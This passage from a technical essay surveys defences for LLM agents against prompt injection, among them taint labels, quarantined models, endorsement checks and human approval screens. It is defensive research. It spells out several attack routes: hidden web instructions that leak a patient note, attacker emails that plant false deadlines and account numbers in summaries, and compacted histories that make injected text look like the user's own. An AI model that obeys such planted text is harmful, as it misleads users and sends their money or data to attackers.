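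Sightline uses attention instead. It records how much weight each of the model's attention heads gives each input. Models also attend to text they don't use, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to identify which inputs the model used. They then set the classifier's threshold so that it would miss no more than a chosen share of real influences on average. If the software can't access the model's internals, as with most commercial models, an open model can process the same text in its place.

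To test this on an agent, the researchers replayed 120 steps from AgentDojo episodes in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was under attack. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels from inputs that had no influence on the output), and the next best method removed 38.3%. Sightline's miss rate, averaged over episodes, was 3.9%. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

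### What a miss does to the guarantee

In a miss, untrusted text influences a tool call, but the software removes the untrusted label. The policy check then treats the call as trusted, so a payment to an attacker would go through.

This makes Sightline's errors much more serious than those of the other two methods. If Siddiqui's method or RTBAS misjudges which text matters, the label is still correct because the model works without the excluded text. With Sightline, the model has already read the attacker's text, so a wrong estimate can make the label wrong.

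The 3.9% is also an average over benchmark episodes whose attacks weren't aimed at Sightline. The statistical guarantee assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has reason to look for calls that don't. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can determine the output while receiving almost no attention. They found no such case in their data, but nobody had tried to create one. The 34 blocked attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and even if they were a random sample, 0 failures in 34 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 8%.

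An operator who wants a guarantee could use Sightline's estimate only to choose which inputs to leave out, then run the model again without them, as Siddiqui's method does. This would require an extra model call, but a mistake in the estimate would no longer produce a false label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes separating information from different sources inside a model as an open research challenge.

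### Endorsing a value without asking anyone

None of these methods helps when the agent needs something from untrusted text. The label is then correct, and the agent can continue only through endorsement. A person can endorse a value by approving it, and software can sometimes endorse one too.

In October 2026, Seip, Markovinović and Hein built such a system, SA-CUA, for agents that operate a computer through its screen (*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, 2026). SA-CUA hides the whole screen from the planning model, then reveals the parts that outsiders can't change, such as menus and toolbars. A quarantined model reads the rest. When the planning model needs a value from a hidden part, the software tries to endorse it.

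In one example, the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post:

1. The quarantined model extracts the name from the post. It may return only a package name, not free text.
2. A component that hasn't seen this name works out which answers would be acceptable, using only trusted sources such as the user's request or what the planning model already knows.
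3. Ordinary software compares the name with those answers.
4. If they match, the name becomes trusted and the planning model can read it. If not, it stays hidden.

If E is the set of acceptable answers and v is the value from the forum, the check is

v ∈ E, where E doesn't depend on v

If an attacker changes the post to name a malicious package, the package fails the check and the agent may not finish the task. But the attacker can't get the malicious package accepted, because they have no influence over E. Asking a second language model whether the package looks right would be much weaker, since an attacker could write a name that persuades that model. If E contains several values, the attacker can still choose among them, so the check is strongest when E contains only one.

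Limiting the format of an answer, as FIDES's constrained queries do, wouldn't stop this attack, because the malicious package name is a valid package name, just as a lookalike email address is a valid address. SA-CUA would check an address against the user's contacts. The CaMeL policy that accepted Bob's usual address in the earlier example works on the same principle.

The researchers compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with the screen-based version of CaMeL described earlier. These are the completion rates with Qwen3.8-27B:

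| Test | Unprotected | CaMeL for screens | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack instructions mixed with content the task needs | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks that replace a value the task needs | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary computer tasks, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either defence, while 46.2% and 43.6% of the attacks in the first two tests succeeded against the unprotected agent. SA-CUA therefore completes much of the work that CaMeL does not. The comparison is somewhat biased in SA-CUA's favour, because the researchers developed the endorsement checks using tasks they had chosen themselves. SA-CUA still completed only a little over half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent.

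Some of that loss is hard to avoid. If Ana asks the agent to buy a laptop that meets certain conditions, there may be no independent evidence to check the seller's description against. SA-CUA also rejects vague requests such as "follow the instructions on screen" and asks the user to be more specific. It treats GitHub as a reliable reference for some checks because many tasks would otherwise be impossible, even though outsiders can publish there. It protects only integrity, so the agent could still post confidential information in public.

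For agents that write drafts, SA-CUA's main limitation is that it can't endorse free text. The software can check an address, a date or a package name against an expected value, but a paragraph has no expected value, so it could endorse Ben's address on the Project X email but not the summary.

### When the words change

Some tools, such as PACE, trace untrusted data by looking for its words in later output. This works when the agent copies something exactly, such as an account number, but it can miss text that the agent paraphrases, summarises or translates, as agents often do.

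*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in "polished analyst language" and include it in a research memo. The memo reveals the patient's cancer treatment without repeating any phrase from the instruction, so a search for matching text finds nothing.

Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for three kinds of connection between a source and a later action:

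- **Content:** it compares the meaning of the two texts as well as their words, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
- **Decisions:** it removes or replaces the source and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can reveal that a poisoned search result made the agent call a different tool, even if none of the result's text appears in the call.
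- **Memory:** it stores the origin of saved notes, so that it can recognise a confidential forecast that the agent saved on Monday and used in a report on Thursday.

NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928 on 400 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of reported connections that are real with the share of real connections that are reported, and a perfect score is 1.

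The comparison is weak evidence about which system is safer. NeuroTaint examines a log after the agent has finished, so it can explain a leak but can't prevent it. FIDES checks labels before each call and deliberately assumes that untrusted text influenced everything after it. If the text had no effect, the benchmark counts this as a false alarm. The researchers also say that FIDES misses the poisoned search result, but in the design Costa and colleagues describe, opening that result would taint the history, and the next tool call would be labeled untrusted whatever its wording.

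Paraphrase therefore defeats trackers that compare texts, but not labels that track everything the model has read. Those labels are prone to label creep, and comparing meanings is not a safe way to reduce it. Shim and colleagues point out that similarity scores fail on short or restructured outputs. For example, a one-word reply can reveal a diagnosis but look almost nothing like the medical record it came from.

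### When the agent compacts its history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the software compacts the history by having a model summarize the earlier messages, and the agent continues from the summary. The summary may mix Ana's instructions with text from strangers' emails without showing which is which.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in November 2026 in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In all of them, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Any defence that trusts the user's messages would therefore trust the summary too.

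They tested the consequences mainly with Progent, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. They had Progent write new permissions for each request because the agent completed 68% of later tasks that way, compared with only 12% when its permissions were fixed at the start.

In one test, the user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by the attacker, gives a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). Progent never allowed this when it worked from the user's own words.

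The newer models that wrote the summaries were good at flagging injected instructions, and did so in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged a false account number stated as a fact. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any system can do if it sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

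p_L − p_A ≤ D

D measures how different the two kinds of record look, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. If an attacker copies the style of a real notice perfectly, D is 0, and the system must accept both kinds equally often, however good the summarising model is.

The researchers solve this by recording who wrote each message when it arrives. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each of the user's messages and keeps those messages unchanged through compaction. Progent reads only the tagged messages, while the agent can still read the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the software grants no permissions. No attack succeeded in 40 attack episodes in which the agent read the summary. With this protection and the summary marked as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the user's tasks. It completed 9 when the summary counted as a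 user message and 27 without compaction.

CaMeL was much less affected than Progent, but 3 of 36 attacks in banking tasks succeeded against it after compaction. None succeeded when the researchers removed the injection from the summary.

The study didn't test FIDES or other systems that label the whole history. Under the ordinary join rule, the summary should get the combined label of all the messages it covers. Storing it as a trusted user message would erase the taint. With the correct label, one opened email keeps the history untrusted after compaction, even if the summary never mentions that email. An agent that keeps emails in hidden variables could avoid this if the summarising model is also given only the variable names, because the summary would then contain nothing from the emails.

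## What can untrusted text still do inside a draft?

Suppose every label in the Project X task is correct. Ana asked for the summary and named Ben as its recipient, so the decision to send it and the address are both trusted. This time the attacker writes to Ana that the project's deadline has moved from 14 March to 28 March and that the supplier has a new bank account. The summary repeats both claims, and the agent sends it to Ben.

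The attacker can do this with or without a hidden instruction. If they present the false claims as news, the quarantined model summarises the email accurately, but the summary is still wrong. If they hide an instruction to the model, they can also change how it reports the other nine emails, for example by making it leave out one that gives the real deadline. Strictly, only the version with the hidden instruction is a prompt injection, so only that version counts as a text-only attack. But neither version changes which actions the agent takes, so a defence that checks only actions misses both.

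*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes two similar attacks. In one, the attacker tells the agent to email all the user's files to a certain address. In the other, the attacker tells it to add a sentence to its answer that gives the same address as the contact for file support. A rule about recipients could block the email but not the sentence, and a user who reads the sentence may then send files to the attacker directly.

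### The same draft under three designs

Under the dual-LLM pattern, the planning model outputs an instruction to send `$VAR2` to Ben, and the controller replaces the variable with the summary. The pattern keeps the summary away from the planning model but doesn't check its text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write a similar step as `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`, where untrusted data fills the blank but the plan fixes the address before the agent reads anything.

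CaMeL runs a policy before sending the email, but the typical rule checks only the recipient. In Willison's example of that rule, the planning model wrote the body, a fixed reminder about a meeting, so an attacker could have influenced only the recipient. In the Project X task, the recipient comes from Ana and the body comes from the quarantined model, but the rule doesn't check the body's tags.

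In FIDES, only the body of the email is untrusted. The permissive policy allows the email if the decision to send it was trusted, or if Ben may read the summary and it contains no untrusted link. The ban on links therefore takes effect only after the planning model has read something untrusted. In the Project X task it hasn't, so an attacker could also get a link to a fake payment page into Ben's summary.

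The changed account number could have done more damage if Ana had asked the agent to pay the supplier. The payment policy that Costa and colleagues tested ignores the labels of arguments, so it would allow a payment to an account number taken from the attacker's email.

None of this breaks the designs' guarantees. Garby and colleagues show that, in their programming language, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. The summary tests as untrusted, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

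### Why the designers exclude these attacks

Costa and colleagues did not count text-only attacks as successful injections because these attacks neither change the agent's actions nor violate confidentiality. The text keeps its untrusted label, so a product could still display the label or block the text. A policy could also accept text only from trusted sources, but Costa and colleagues warn that this could greatly reduce how much work the agent completes.

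Costa and colleagues' results suggest that hiding text from the planning model doesn't keep it from the user. With policy checks on, AgentDojo scored 14 attacks as successful against the planner that can't open hidden variables, all in the travel environment. Costa and colleagues reviewed these and counted none as real injections. That planner's model reads no untrusted text, so in at least some of these cases the attacker's sentence probably reached the user inside a variable.

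Text-only attacks are also outside CaMeL's stated goals. Jacob and colleagues exclude inputs that mislead a model with false information, reasoning that such inputs may do harm but don't change the model's task. They write that a user can "safely" read a quarantined model's summary of an email, but the summary is safe only in the sense that it can't take over the planning model.

Narisetty and colleagues are more worried. In their June 2026 review, they list misleading summaries among the harms that would remain even if every defence of this kind worked perfectly. They warn that "this undefended channel grows" as people act on more agent-written text.

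The exclusion is defensible, because labels can't show whether a deadline is correct, and a human assistant might also pass on a convincing false email. But an agent that summarises can make the deception easier. Ben might have noticed an unfamiliar sender if he had received the original message, but he gets the new account number in an email from Ana.

### Allowing only trusted text

The most direct restriction is to require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision. This would block the false summary, but it would also block every other summary of mail from outsiders.

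Costa and colleagues don't measure the cost, but their classification of AgentDojo's tasks gives a rough upper limit on what would survive. It shows how many tasks an agent can complete without any model reading untrusted text:

| Environment | Tasks | Tasks that need no model to read untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 19 |
| Travel | 20 | 0 |
| Banking | 16 | 3 |
| Slack | 21 | 4 |
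| Total | 97 | 26 |

If a policy kept untrusted text out of every tool call and every reply, the agent could complete at most

26 ÷ 97 ≈ 27%

of the tasks. The real figure would be lower, since some of the 26 involve passing on untrusted text unread, such as forwarding an email. A company that counted mail from its own staff as trusted would lose less.

A less drastic option is to limit which sources the agent can draw on. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a password-reset link, and the FIDES agent returns the wrong one because it can't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent with access to the labels could return only links from trusted addresses. Ana's agent could summarise only emails from colleagues. Ben would then miss any genuine news from the supplier, and a colleague who believed the false deadline could still pass it on.

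Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted if a prompt injection classifier finds nothing wrong with it, though they caution against relying too much on such detectors. For false content, this would be worse than doing nothing, because even a perfect classifier would pass an email that contains no instructions. The software would then label the false deadline as trusted, and a policy that requires trusted arguments would allow it.

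### Blocking links

Links are easier to restrict because ordinary software can find them. Willison proposes that an assistant show clickable links only to sites on an allow-list, which won't expose private data even through their access logs. The rule in FIDES's permissive policy depends on whether the decision to send was trusted, but to protect Ben, the allow-list would have to apply either way.

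A test case from Peters-Gill and colleagues shows why a safe plan isn't enough. The user asks a team of agents to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contains an instruction to send a malicious link to another user. Multi-CaMeL prevents the extra message by passing the feedback to the Slack agent as a hidden variable. But that variable is still the text of the message to Dora, so if the quarantined model copied the link into the feedback, Dora would receive it unless a policy on links stopped it.

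An allow-list can block links that people need, such as invitations to video calls and links to shared documents. Any new supplier or customer may use a site that isn't on the list. A rule about links also doesn't stop the false deadline or the account number.

### Allowing only typed fields

A system can replace free text with typed fields, such as dates, numbers and choices from a list. The quarantined model fills in the fields, and ordinary software inserts them into fixed sentences, such as "The deadline is [date]" and "The supplier's account number is [eight digits]." This prevents the attacker from adding sentences of their own, and a date has no room for an instruction to Ben's AI assistant.

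But it doesn't make the answers true. Suppose the Project X summary had these fields:

| Field | Permitted format | Correct answer | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | a date | 14 March | 28 March |
| Is the project delayed? | true or false | true | false |
| Supplier's account | eight digits | 20415538 | 73920164 |
| Supplier's contact | an email address | the supplier's address | the attacker's address |

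Everything in the last column has the right format. An eight-digit field has 100 million possible values, and the attacker needs only one, the number of an account they control. Checking that the account exists wouldn't help, since the attacker's account exists too.

In an example from *L3M* (2026), a proposed system for running self-improving agents, a quarantined model reads a bug report and may return only one of three words. The paper says this limits how far the report can steer the answer, "not whether the answer is right".

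A wrong answer of the right type can also trigger an action. In one FIDES example, a user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The planning model reads a single true-or-false answer and makes the booking. Someone who could falsify the ratings could get the hotel booked without writing any instructions.

Typed fields make it easier to limit the damage. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and a maximum for every number the quarantined model returns. If Ana's company set the maximum payment at $5,000, the attacker couldn't ask for $50,000. The design has no such limits for dates, so an attacker could set a false deadline to any date.

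Numbers can also be combined so that no single source decides the result. Jacob and colleagues designed a shopping agent whose quarantined model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planning model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. Suppose nine honest reviews have these support scores:

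2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7

The median is 4. A fake review with a score of 10 raises it only to 4.5, and an attacker would need more fake reviews than there are honest ones to set it freely. Taking the median works when many independent people answer the same question. But a project deadline may appear in only one or two emails, and a median of account numbers is meaningless.

Fields can also be wrong without an attacker. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an agent that couldn't get data for the requested machine or period sometimes returned data for a similar one. The requesting agent was following a program written in advance and could continue without noticing the substitution. A summary's "March costs" field could then contain February's costs.

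The main drawback of typed fields is that they can't express most of what people put in emails. For example, Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent uses typed fields for the proposed meeting times but leaves the meeting description as free text in a hidden variable. It then copies the description into the user's calendar, including any text an attacker put in it.

### Quoting the source

The agent could also send Ben the original emails, or exact quotations from them. FIDES can forward emails without any model reading them, so an instruction to write an empty summary would have no effect on the agent. Ben would also see who made each claim, including that the new account number came from a stranger. But he would have to read ten emails instead of a summary, and he might see confidential details that a summary would have left out.

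Short quotations would save him some reading. Software could check that each quoted sentence appears word for word in the cited email. A quarantined model that followed an injection then couldn't invent a statement by Carla, but it could still choose misleading sentences or leave out the email with the correct deadline.

A version of the map-reduce pattern would limit this further. A separate quarantined model could summarise each email, and ordinary software could list the summaries under the senders' names. The attacker's email could then change only its own entry. Ben might see that Carla gives the deadline as 14 March and an unknown sender gives it as 28 March, a conflict that a single combined summary could hide. But the text would be longer and more repetitive, because no model would have combined the entries or removed duplicates. The published tests of CaMeL and FIDES don't measure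 how well this would work.

### Showing the label

Displaying the untrusted label beside the text doesn't prevent the agent from doing any of its work. In the hotel example, the agent's reply contains a variable name in place of the summary of the reviews, and the developer can choose whether to replace the name with the summary. An application could insert the summary and mark it as untrusted.

One label for a whole summary isn't very informative, though, because almost every summary of outside mail would carry it, whether or not anyone had tampered with the mail. Labels on individual statements would be more useful, but the software can't safely assign them when one model reads all ten emails together. Summarizing each email separately would solve that problem. The label also has to reach the person who acts on the text. Ana may see a warning in her own application, but Ben receives an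 ordinary email from her and won't see the warning unless the agent writes it into the message.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* goes further by adding a user review when a task needs free text. The user sees the agent's question, the untrusted content that the quarantined model read and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer. Ana can then check a claim against the original email, but she has to do this for every free-text answer, and the email may contain the same false deadline.

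Software could also look for suspicious content in the draft. Tallam and Miller propose scanning the output for hidden commands, suspicious links and contradictions with the task, but a false deadline would pass all three checks. Willison is sceptical of using AI to detect injections but might make an exception for warnings about attempts to trick the user into copying out private data, because it is acceptable for a warning to be overcautious.

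The same reasoning could apply to particular kinds of content. Ordinary software could highlight any bank account number that came from an untrusted source and show who sent it. This would draw attention to the supplier's new account, and the warning would stay rare because few emails contain account numbers. Highlighting dates would work less well for catching the deadline, because almost every email about a project contains them.

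## Can a person's approval before sending be dropped?

A warning about a new account number helps only if someone sees it before the agent pays. Most agents on the market can ask for the user's approval first. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked at 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen ask the user to approve actions while the agent is running, and none let users label data as trusted or untrusted.

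Labels could replace a person's approval for some drafts, mainly those in which the agent moves data without rewriting it, but not for summaries or code changes, where the content itself may be harmful.

### How carefully people approve

The main argument for dropping approvals is that many people don't read the requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people probably read the requests less carefully than the figures suggest. The paper also cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests, but a high approval rate doesn't prove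 carelessness when most requests are harmless.

In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. These findings support asking for approval selectively. They are less encouraging for drafted email, because Ana expects the Project X summary and has no reason to check it closely.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do (some reports fall into both groups). Even attentive users may miss a deception. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed that a compromised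 agent was deceiving them.

### Counting the approvals that labels save

A policy check can let compliant actions through and ask a person only when a rule fails, as Microsoft's Teams rule does when a message would reach someone new. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues proposed two ways to measure how much approval this saves. The first, which they call the human-in-the-loop load, adds up the approvals an agent needs:

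approval load = tool calls that break a policy, summed over all completed tasks

The second is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with k approvals or fewer ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone. TCR@∞ is the share it finishes if a person approves everything.

The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would say yes each time. They left failed tasks out of the approval load because the agent kept retrying a blocked action in most of those runs, and a real user would have stopped it.

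By these measures, the losses reported for FIDES look less serious. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that got no approvals with an unprotected agent that never had to ask for any. Kolluri and colleagues argue that real agents without labels ask for approval before consequential actions, so a fair comparison gives both agents the same number of approvals.

### An agent that plans around the rules

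In FIDES, the planning model doesn't know the policies and may break one by accident. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model tries to avoid needing approval:

1. The description of each tool states its policy, and the model keeps track of the label of its own history.
2. Before opening a hidden variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
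3. If one of those calls requires a trusted decision, the model can ask the user to endorse the data. The software then marks the data as trusted, and the model can read it without tainting its history.
4. If none of them does, the model opens the variable without asking. Its history becomes untrusted, so the software opens all the other variables too, since hiding them no longer helps.

Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. An agent that simply opens the email must ask for ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once and then complete all ten items.

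The researchers left out a similar option for releasing confidential data. They thought it better to ask about each release, because whether it is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

They compared Prudentia on AgentDojo with FIDES and two simpler agents. The basic agent has no labels and asks before every consequential action. The basic agent with labels asks only when an action breaks a policy. This table shows the approval load, averaged over five runs:

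| Model | Basic | Basic with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

And this one shows the share of tasks each agent completed without any approval (TCR@0):

| Model | Basic | Basic with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
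| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

Adding labels to the basic agent changes only when it asks for approval, and removes between a fifth and a third of the approvals. With GPT-5, Prudentia needs about one approval for every eleven tasks it completes, while the basic agent needs about three for every four. Prudentia also completes more tasks when approvals are unlimited, 80.0% compared with 72.3%.

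GPT-4o is the exception, because with that model FIDES needs fewer approvals than Prudentia and completes more tasks without a person's approval. Planning around the rules therefore seems to require a model that reasons well. The approval load for FIDES is low partly because failed tasks don't count towards it, and FIDES completes only 56.3% of tasks with GPT-4o even with unlimited approvals.

Prudentia's planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the only model with cost estimates, it costs roughly twice as much per task as FIDES, though still only 4 to 6 cents.

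On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals on average, and 15% to 61% of the attacks diverted it from its task. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to read untrusted text, so this result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

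The approval load counts all questions equally, which I think makes endorsement look better than it is. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list, an agent that asks about every action will show it as a separate request. An agent that asks once will show it as one line in a longer email, and if the user endorses the email, all eleven actions go ahead. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and stop anything harmful, but the survey evidence makes this doubtful.

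### Do people answer better when software asks less?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people will take selective questions more seriously, as those who favour them hope. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

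One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model filters requests | Standing rules |
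|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who saw fewer requests were no more careful with them. Participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

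The experiment took about 11 minutes, too short to show the fatigue that builds up over weeks of use. The groups also differed in more than the number of requests, and late in the study all new participants were assigned to the standing-rules group. The results don't support the idea that asking people less often is enough to make them careful, though they also don't show that selective questions make people careless.

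### What a passed check leaves unchecked

Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. A model can also misunderstand the user or make something up, and labels don't show this. Zhong and colleagues list the model's own wrong actions as a cause in 130 of the 290 reports of file misuse, and prompt injection in only 21. People may notice a deleted folder more readily than a stolen password, so the reports probably understate injection, but ordinary mistakes clearly cause a large share of the harm.

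The policy allowed such a mistake in the FIDES banking test described earlier, where the agent changed the user's password on a guess, because of one large payment whose description it hadn't read. Reading the description would have better informed the decision, but it would also have made the agent's history untrusted, so the policy would have blocked the password change.

Costa and colleagues are right that no policy was violated. An integrity label records who could have influenced a decision, not whether the agent had good grounds for it. A commit gate could have helped here, but only if it showed the user what the agent had left unread. For example, "Change password because of one large payment, description not read?" would have given the user a reason to look at the payment, while "Change password?" would not.

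Text-only attacks also pass, because an answer to the user isn't an action under the policies in these tests. In one run that Kolluri and colleagues print, the user asks for a link to reset a password, and the search returns two emails with different senders. Prudentia opens the one from the company's own address, copies the link and finishes without asking the user anything. It chose correctly, but if it had picked the other email, the user would have received that link without warning too.

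Labels can also be wrong. GitHub's server labels files in private repositories as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted a customer's email into one. A person who approves every draft may catch the result of such an error, but a person who is asked only when a rule fails won't see that draft, because the wrong label lets it pass.

Finally, many data-dependent tasks still require the user's decision. If Ana asks her agent to pay an attached bill, she has to endorse the bill or approve the payment. Prudentia reduces the number of these decisions but can't eliminate them.

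### Approval as endorsement by a person

Kolluri and colleagues treat endorsing data and approving an action as alternatives. Approval can also be seen as a kind of endorsement. This is my interpretation, but it helps explain when approval is worth asking for.

Before Ana approves the Project X email, the software sees it as

send_email^T (recipient^T, body^U)

By approving it, she lets the software treat the body as trusted for this one email:

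send_email^T (recipient^T, body^T)

Ana can reliably endorse a value only if she can check it against something the attacker couldn't influence. The earlier system for automatic endorsement used a list of acceptable answers for this. Ana knows Ben's address, so she can endorse it reliably, but she doesn't know the supplier's new account number. If she checks it by opening the email it came from, she will see the same number even if an attacker supplied it, so her approval adds no protection. She would have to call the supplier on a phone number she already had.

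A single click can also combine two decisions. If the summary draws on an email Ben isn't allowed to read, Ana's approval both endorses the text and declassifies it. She might be in a good position to decide whether Ben may see the figures, but not whether they are correct. If the prompt is only "Send this email?", she can't tell which of these she is being asked to judge.

Endorsement is always for a stated purpose, so the approval should cover only the exact draft Ana saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the actual tool, file and recipient, and repeating the check if any of them changes after the review. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one version and send another.

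The purpose of an approval also matters after sending. Ben's agent will probably treat an email from Ana as trusted because she is a colleague. If she approved the summary without reading it, the attacker's false deadline is now labeled trusted in Ben's system. Her approval meant that the email could go to Ben, not that every statement in it was true, so a careful system would send the original sources with the email.

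### Keeping the labels with a saved draft

People often approve messages some time after the agent writes them. The agent may write ten replies overnight and leave them in Ana's drafts folder for the morning. An ordinary drafts folder stores the recipients, subject and text, but not the labels, so when she reviews the drafts, the software can no longer show her that an account number came from a stranger.

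The loss also affects later policy checks. If another agent opens the draft, it finds a text in Ana's own mailbox and may treat it as hers. To prevent this, the software has to save several things with the draft:

- the label and source of each field, including the permitted readers of the text and any attachments
- whether the agent had read anything untrusted when it decided to write the draft
- which version a person has approved, and for which recipients

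The system should also repeat the policy check when the draft is sent, since the mailing list's members may have changed overnight. If Ana edits the text, the sentences she writes are trusted, but those she leaves unchanged keep their old label.

Microsoft's prototype sends labels as metadata with each tool call, and Microsoft suggests that approval dialogs could highlight where untrusted data came from. A mail program would still have to store and display that metadata.

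YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, already does something similar for files. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or rejects them, and the agent can't accept its own changes. It also records which files the agent tried to open and which permissions the user gave, and shows this record beside the changes, even if the user reviews them in a later session. But YoloFS doesn't track which text influenced a change, so it can't show that a line of code came from a stranger's bug report.

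### Screens that state the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested what a reviewer should see. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent put the full invoice rows in `report.csv`. The agent then requests approval to email this file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains the full rows.

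In November 2026, the researchers reported an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers. They assigned 20 people to each of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
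| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a log in time order as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen quotes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't mark this as forbidden, so the reviewer has to make that judgment.

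Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

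Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. Real attacks are much rarer, so people would probably be less alert. The unsafe requests in the test also broke a restriction the user had stated, but a text-only attack such as a false deadline doesn't, so reviewers might miss more of those.

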